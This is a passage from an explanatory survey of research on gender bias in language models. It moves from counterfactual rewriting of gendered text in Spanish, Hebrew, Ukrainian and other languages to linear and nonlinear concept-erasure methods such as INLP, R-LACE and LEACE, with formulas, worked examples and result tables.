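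| Training text | El ingeniero bueno | La ingeniera buena | Incorrect: el ingeniera bueno | Incorrect: la ingeniero buena | Stereotyping | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | -27.63 | -31.34 | -32.22 | -33.22 | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Word swapping | -27.80 | -31.65 | -27.06 | -32.80 | 3.85 | 0.21 |
| Agreement model | -28.50 | -30.46 | -33.49 | -33.56 | 1.96 | 4.05 |

If these are natural logarithms, the masculine phrase was about 41 times as likely as the feminine one before treatment and about 7 times as likely after it. Word swapping left this ratio almost unchanged and damaged the grammar. The model trained on swapped words gave "el ingeniera bueno" a higher likelihood than the correct masculine phrase. The first published version of the paper gives a stereotyping score of 6.2 for word swapping, which would mean it made the bias much worse, but the score calculated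 from the likelihoods in the same table is about 3.8.

This phrase also makes word swapping look less effective than it was. For "the smart engineer", stereotyping fell from 2.95 to 0.82 with word swapping and 0.93 with the agreement model. For "the beautiful engineer", it fell from 2.47 to 0.60 and 0.91. The agreement model's main advantage on these phrases was better grammar.

The method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across the four languages, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Word swapping reduced it in only some of them. According to the abstract, the method reduces stereotyping "without any sacrifice to grammaticality". The results section makes a weaker claim, which excludes Hebrew, where the model was least accurate. For the other languages, it says only that the method harms grammar less than word swapping does and sometimes improves it.

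The test covers four adjectives: "good" and "bad", which should apply equally to men and women, and "smart" and "beautiful", which the researchers expected to reveal stereotypes. But the ratio reflects both how often male engineers are mentioned and how they are described. In the original Spanish model, the ratio for "smart" was only 0.48 higher than for "beautiful", so most of the measured bias came from the noun. Some of that is probably convention, since Spanish also uses the masculine for an engineer of unknown gender. The ratio for "bad" was just 0.58, but the list of test phrases has "el ingeniero mal" where Spanish needs "malo", which probably made the masculine phrase less likely.

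Short sentence openings are also a poor test of grammar in longer sentences, where conjunctions and distant verbs cause problems. The test used the same nouns that the method had rebalanced in the training text, so it shows that the rebalancing worked, but not that a translation system or hiring tool built on the model would treat women more fairly.

### Rewriting with large language models

Researchers now call this task gender rewriting. *GeNRe* (2025), a system that rewrites French with collective nouns to avoid gender, extends the term from switching between masculine and feminine to include neutral and inclusive wording. It lists earlier systems for Arabic, German, Portuguese and French. The Arabic one, by Habash and colleagues, appeared in the same year as the Spanish and Hebrew method.

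A large language model can in principle do all four steps from one instruction. Nahurna and Romanyshyn (2025), in *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique*, tried this in Ukrainian, where nouns, adjectives and past-tense verbs all have gender. In their 1,513 original sentences, 83% of the job titles were masculine and 3.8% feminine. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, instructions, examples and a choice of names, and asked sixteen native speakers to check its output. The reviewers accepted 58.5% of the sentences unchanged, corrected 37.6% and rejected 3.9% as too difficult or ambiguous. The errors included failures of agreement, feminine job titles that do not exist, and needless changes to names.

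These figures are not directly comparable to the 90% for Spanish word forms, because they count whole sentences, and a single wrong word means a sentence needs correction. Nahurna and Romanyshyn did not run the older method for comparison, and current models would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini. They also trained Aya-101, an open model, on the corrected sentences. It then matched the reference job titles 82% of the time, compared with 30% before training and 65% for GPT-4o-mini.

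They then used the rewritten sentences to train a system that finds names and job titles in text. It found 80% of feminine job titles, up from 69%, but 59% of masculine ones, down from 64%. This is evidence of an effect on a practical task, which the 2019 experiments lacked.

Machine translation has the same agreement problem, because English often leaves out gender that the target language must mark. Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, translated sentences about 81 occupations with two open systems. For "Tom is a" followed by an occupation, both gave the right gender 91.4% of the time. For "Anne is a", one was right 13.6% of the time and the other 42.0%. Correcting the gender with a Ukrainian language model raised these figures to 79.0% and 82.7%. Some corrected sentences still had a feminine adjective with a masculine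 job title, a mismatch that the agreement model was meant to prevent. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) likewise reports that most of the models tested produced masculine forms when the English was ambiguous, though one often produced feminine forms.

Neutral wording is harder still in languages where almost every noun for a person has a gender. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) found in manual checks that 40% of Italian rewrites were fully neutral and 38% were still fully gendered. The model did better when it could use newly invented gender-neutral endings, which replaced the gender markers in 64% of outputs.

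Researchers still use simple word lists for English. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps gendered words by fixed rules during training, because having a language model rewrite every response would take far more computation and could introduce unwanted changes.

### Measuring bias across languages

Tests of bias now cover many more languages than the four tested in 2019. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, measured 16 gender stereotypes in English and 29 other European languages. In all 24 models they tested, the strongest stereotypes included that women are beautiful and empathetic and that men are strong and professional. Larger models had stronger stereotypes, and models trained to follow instructions still had them. *GRUFF* (2026) introduced the first large German test of whether a model keeps using the right pronoun for a person.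 Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, used language models to examine how training corpora in languages such as Spanish represent men and women.

Cotterell continued to work on gender across languages, co-advising Karolina Stańczak's doctoral thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, submitted to the University of Copenhagen in November 2023. The thesis focuses on measuring bias, for example in what multilingual models associate with male and female politicians. In one chapter, written with Cotterell, Stańczak examines whether an inanimate noun's grammatical gender influences how people describe the thing it names. The 2019 method left such nouns unchanged, as in the German example with the word for "chair". In two other chapters written with Cotterell, she develops ways to find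 which parts of a model's internal representations encode grammatical properties such as gender.

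## From removing gender bias to erasing concepts from representations

At the end of the names paper, Hall Maudslay and colleagues wrote that it was "becoming increasingly evident that gender bias is not linear in embedding space". If so, the projection method cannot remove all of the bias, because it removes only linear structure. A year later, Vargas and Cotterell tested this with a version of projection that can also remove nonlinear structure.

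### Testing whether the bias is linear

Their method maps each word vector $w$ to a longer vector $\Phi(w)$, whose extra coordinates might be squares and products of the original ones. A straight direction in the larger space can correspond to a curve in the original space. Because the larger space may have infinitely many dimensions, the method never computes $\Phi(w)$ itself. It uses a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that gives the inner product of two mapped words directly: $\kappa(w,z) = \Phi(w)\cdot\Phi(z)$. Once the method has removed $K$ gender directions from both words, their inner product is

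$$\kappa(w,z) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k(w)\,\beta_k(z),$$

where $\beta_k(w)$ is the component of $\Phi(w)$ along the $k$-th direction. If the kernel is the ordinary inner product, this is the same as the linear method.

The nonlinear versions did no better than the linear one. On Word2Vec embeddings, a classifier could recover the original gender leaning of 97.4% of strongly biased words before treatment, 70.2% after linear projection and 71.6% after projection with the RBF kernel, which measures similarity by distance. The WEAT effect size for careers and family fell from 1.62 to 1.33 with the linear method and 1.32 with the RBF kernel. On GloVe embeddings, most kernels again matched the linear method, but with the Laplace kernel a classifier could still recover the gender leaning of 91.4% of the words.

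Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, but added that their results apply only to their own kernel method and that a better nonlinear technique "may very well exist". The caveat matters because a good deal of gender information survived both treatments, as 70% is far above the 50% expected from guessing. Both versions also used the same short list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she", to locate gender, so changing the kernel would not have helped if the list was the weak point.

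### Learning which directions to remove

Earlier in 2020, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues) had replaced the list with directions learned from data. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender, at which point the vectors are "linearly guarded".

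Removing learned directions worked much better than removing hand-picked ones. A linear classifier identified a word's gender leaning 54.4% of the time after INLP removed ten directions from GloVe, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by word pairs. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy was 49.3%, and the male and female clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found were almost gone. But a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Words also kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

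The researchers also tested INLP on a practical task, predicting people's professions from about 393,000 online biographies. They measured unfairness with the true-positive-rate gap. For a profession $y$, this is the difference between the shares of men and women in that profession whom the classifier correctly identifies:

$$\mathrm{GAP}_y = P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{man},\, Y = y) - P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{woman},\, Y = y).$$

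If a classifier recognises 60% of male nurses and 80% of female nurses, the gap for nurses is $-0.20$. To get a single score, the researchers squared the gaps for all 28 professions, averaged them and took the square root. With BERT representations, INLP cut this score from 0.184 to 0.095, while profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. INLP used 300 classifiers, which suggests that it removed more than necessary.

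### Erasure as a game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the smallest set of directions to remove. Cotterell was one of the four authors. They described erasure as a game in which a linear predictor $\theta$ tries to recover the concept and a projection $P$, which may remove only $k$ directions, tries to prevent it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\left(y_n,\;\theta^{\top}P x_n\right).$$

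Here $x_n$ is a representation, $y_n$ is its label for the concept, and the loss $\ell$ measures the predictor's error.

For least-squares regression, the game has an exact solution that removes only one direction. Put the representations in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, with both centred so that their averages are zero. Let $P$ remove the direction $X^{\top}y$, which is the covariance between the representations and the labels, up to scale. Then $PX^{\top}y = 0$, and the middle term of the squared error disappears:

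$$\lVert y - XP\theta\rVert^2 = \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,\theta^{\top}PX^{\top}y + \lVert XP\theta\rVert^2 = \lVert y\rVert^2 + \lVert XP\theta\rVert^2.$$

The predictor can do no better than $\theta = 0$, which ignores the representations and has an error of $\lVert y\rVert^2$. No projection can force a larger error, because $\theta = 0$ is always available. The solution is therefore

$$P = I - \frac{X^{\top}y\,y^{\top}X}{y^{\top}XX^{\top}y}.$$

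For example, take the points (2, 2) and (2, -2) with the label +1, and (-2, 1) and (-2, -1) with the label -1. Multiplying each point by its label and summing gives $X^{\top}y = (8, 0)$, so the method removes the first coordinate. The remaining coordinates are 2 and -2 for the first group and 1 and -1 for the second. Least squares fits a slope of zero to these, so it can't use them to predict the label. But their squares are always 4 in the first group and 1 in the second, which is enough to recover every label.

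INLP would instead remove the direction of the best regression, $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$. The two directions are the same in this example because the coordinates are uncorrelated, but they generally differ, and INLP then needs extra rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) supports removing a single direction. One well-chosen projection protected word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed their neighbours less, although INLP did better on WEAT.

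Classification has no such formula. The researchers' method for it, R-LACE, alternates small improvements to the predictor and the projection. It allows blends of projections, which makes the game easier to solve, and converts the result into a true projection at the end. They tested it on the same biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. "Fine-tuned" means they had first trained BERT itself to predict professions.

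| BERT representations | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, untreated | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| Original, R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| Original, INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| Original, INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned, untreated | 0 | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, R-LACE | 1 | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |

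R-LACE removed all linearly detectable gender information with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting professions, but the gap in true-positive rates between men and women within each profession shrank by only a quarter. In the fine-tuned model, the gap changed by less than the usual variation between runs. This is likely in part because removing linearly detectable gender across a whole dataset can leave it predictable within a single profession, such as nursing. The INLP researchers had pointed out this limitation and therefore trained each of INLP's classifiers on one profession chosen at random.

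Ravfogel and colleagues wrote that the link between predicting gender and the gap "is not clear cut". They urged practitioners not to regard R-LACE as a "solution" to bias, and to measure its effect in the setting where they plan to use it.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

As in the four-point example, nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender after R-LACE, with over 90% accuracy on GloVe. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this by playing the same game in the larger spaces that kernels define. They then trained a neural network to map the change back to the original vectors. They hypothesized that some kernel would capture gender completely, so that removing gender in that kernel's space would stop every classifier from recovering it.

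They found no such kernel. Erasure usually gave some protection against a classifier with the same kernel and settings. For polynomial kernels, for example, the classifier's accuracy fell from over 99% to an average of 59%. But when the classifier used a polynomial kernel with different settings, its accuracy was 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender 97% of the time, whichever kernel the researchers used for erasure.

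The WEAT results were very different, with the effect size for science against arts falling from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one. This helps to explain the 2020 result, because Vargas and Cotterell had relied partly on WEAT, which cannot distinguish linear from nonlinear erasure if both lower the score equally. They also tested gender recovery with only one type of classifier. After INLP, that type did no better than chance on GloVe, while the small neural network reached 85%. So the 2020 paper showed that its kernel method had no advantage over linear projection, but not that gender information is linear. The remark in the names paper has held up better on that point.

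### Guarantees for linear and nonlinear erasure

Cotterell and Ravfogel kept working on the linear problem, where proofs are possible. In 2023, they and Goldberg published a paper on log-linear guardedness, the condition in which no log-linear classifier (the type used in logistic regression) can predict a concept better than by always guessing its most common value. The same year, they published *LEACE* with Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and other colleagues. *LEACE* presents a method that achieves guardedness with a single formula. They proved that the method stops all linear classifiers from detecting a concept while changing the representations as little as possible.

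The four points show how such a guarantee can work. Without the first coordinate, both groups have an average of zero, so any linear score also has the same average in both groups. Logistic regression uses a convex loss, so a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. The classifier therefore can't lower its loss by using the remaining coordinate. The guarantee covers classifiers trained with convex losses, but a hand-picked rule that labels everything above 1.5 as +1 still gets three of the four points right.

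*LEACE* also introduced "concept scrubbing", which erases a concept at every layer of a language model. The paper used it to measure how much models rely on parts of speech, a question unrelated to bias.

Recent work has returned to nonlinear erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looked for a projection that gives each group the same distribution of vectors, not just the same average. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover concepts after earlier nonlinear methods. Their method directly reduces the statistical dependence between the concept and the representation.

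Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trained two networks together. An encoder $e$ turns a representation $x$ into an erased version, and a decoder $d$ reconstructs $x$ from that version and the person's gender $c$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - d(e(x_i), c_i)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(X), C),$$

where HSIC measures statistical dependence of any form, linear or not, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise it. The decoder already has the gender label, so the erased version needs to contain only everything else. If reconstruction is perfect and the erased version is fully independent of gender, no classifier of any kind can recover gender from it.

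On BERT biographies, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74% when gender accuracy was about 56%, close to chance. At the same level of gender accuracy, the better version of Obliviator had a profession accuracy of about 61%. But the proof assumes that everything else in a representation is independent of gender, and profession is not. When the two are linked, a method cannot erase gender completely and also keep everything about profession. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised, that training may not reach the conditions in the proof, and that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee".

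### Turning edited representations back into text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, connected erasure with the earlier idea of editing training text. Citing the names paper, they noted that changing pronouns and names may not be enough, because text also conveys gender in subtler ways. Their method converts a biography into a vector, edits the vector, and turns the result back into text. For the last step, a language model generates a text and corrects it over 20 rounds by comparing its vector with the edited vector.

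The researchers compared three edits. LEACE erases gender from the vectors. MiMiC, a 2024 method that Cotterell also worked on, shifts the vectors of one gender so that their average and spread match those of the other. MiMiC+ does the same, then pushes the vectors further toward the other gender. The researchers added the resulting texts to the original biographies and trained a profession classifier on both. The gap below is the same measure as before, but in percentage points.

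| Training text | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42% | 14.27 |
| Gender markers deleted | 85.33% | 11.22 |
| Original plus LEACE texts | 86.59% | 12.95 |
| Original plus MiMiC texts | 86.12% | 12.13 |
| Original plus MiMiC+ texts | 85.76% | 10.59 |

All three edits reduced the gap, but only MiMiC+ did better than deleting pronouns and other gender markers, and only by 0.63 points. The paper describes the augmented data in general as fairer than deletion, but its figures do not support this for LEACE or MiMiC. The comparison also leaves out the most obvious alternative, swapping gendered words and names directly.

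MiMiC+ also produced the most stereotyped text. In one example, it turned Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer who handles "a variety of different issues", into "Ms. Barry", who practises family law, including child custody. When the researchers changed doctors from male to female, "Dr." often became "Ms". These changes show which stereotypes the vectors contain, but they make the texts questionable as training data. A classifier could learn from them that female lawyers do family law, even as its overall gap shrinks.

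LEACE did not produce neutral text either. Human readers judged 11% of the original biographies of women to be about men, and 66% after LEACE erased gender. The language model apparently often defaulted to "he" when it had no gender to work from. The method also changes details unrelated to gender, such as numbers and places, because the conversion back to text is imperfect.

### How far the bias work led to erasure

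Some of the later papers build on Cotterell's earlier bias research. The names paper thanks Francisco Vargas Palomo for finding errors in its proofs, and Vargas and Cotterell reused one of those proofs in a 2020 paper. The R-LACE paper extended the linear subspace hypothesis from that 2020 paper beyond gender bias to any concept. It also applied the method to photographs, to remove concepts such as "glasses" and "smile". Vargas also co-wrote the kernel version, which cites the names paper.

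The other source of this work, at least as important, is Bar-Ilan University. Ravfogel, Goldberg, Gonen and Yanai Elazar developed INLP there with Michael Twiton, an independent researcher, and without Cotterell. They were responding to *Lipstick on a Pig* and to Goldberg's earlier work on removing demographic information from text representations. They already presented erasure as a general tool, and their first example was word vectors that ignore tense. R-LACE adopted INLP's type of projection, word data and biography test, and it cites neither of Cotterell's 2019 papers on editing text. Ravfogel and colleagues used the tense example again in slides for a talk on R-LACE.

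Gonen, who co-wrote *Lipstick on a Pig*, the names paper and INLP, is the most direct link between the two groups. Cotterell does not seem to have commented publicly on how his bias research relates to his work on erasure. Erasure techniques developed from the projection method, which the names paper had argued against, and draw little on swapping words in text. Neither Vargas and Cotterell nor the R-LACE paper cites the method for Spanish and Hebrew, so it has no visible part in this history.
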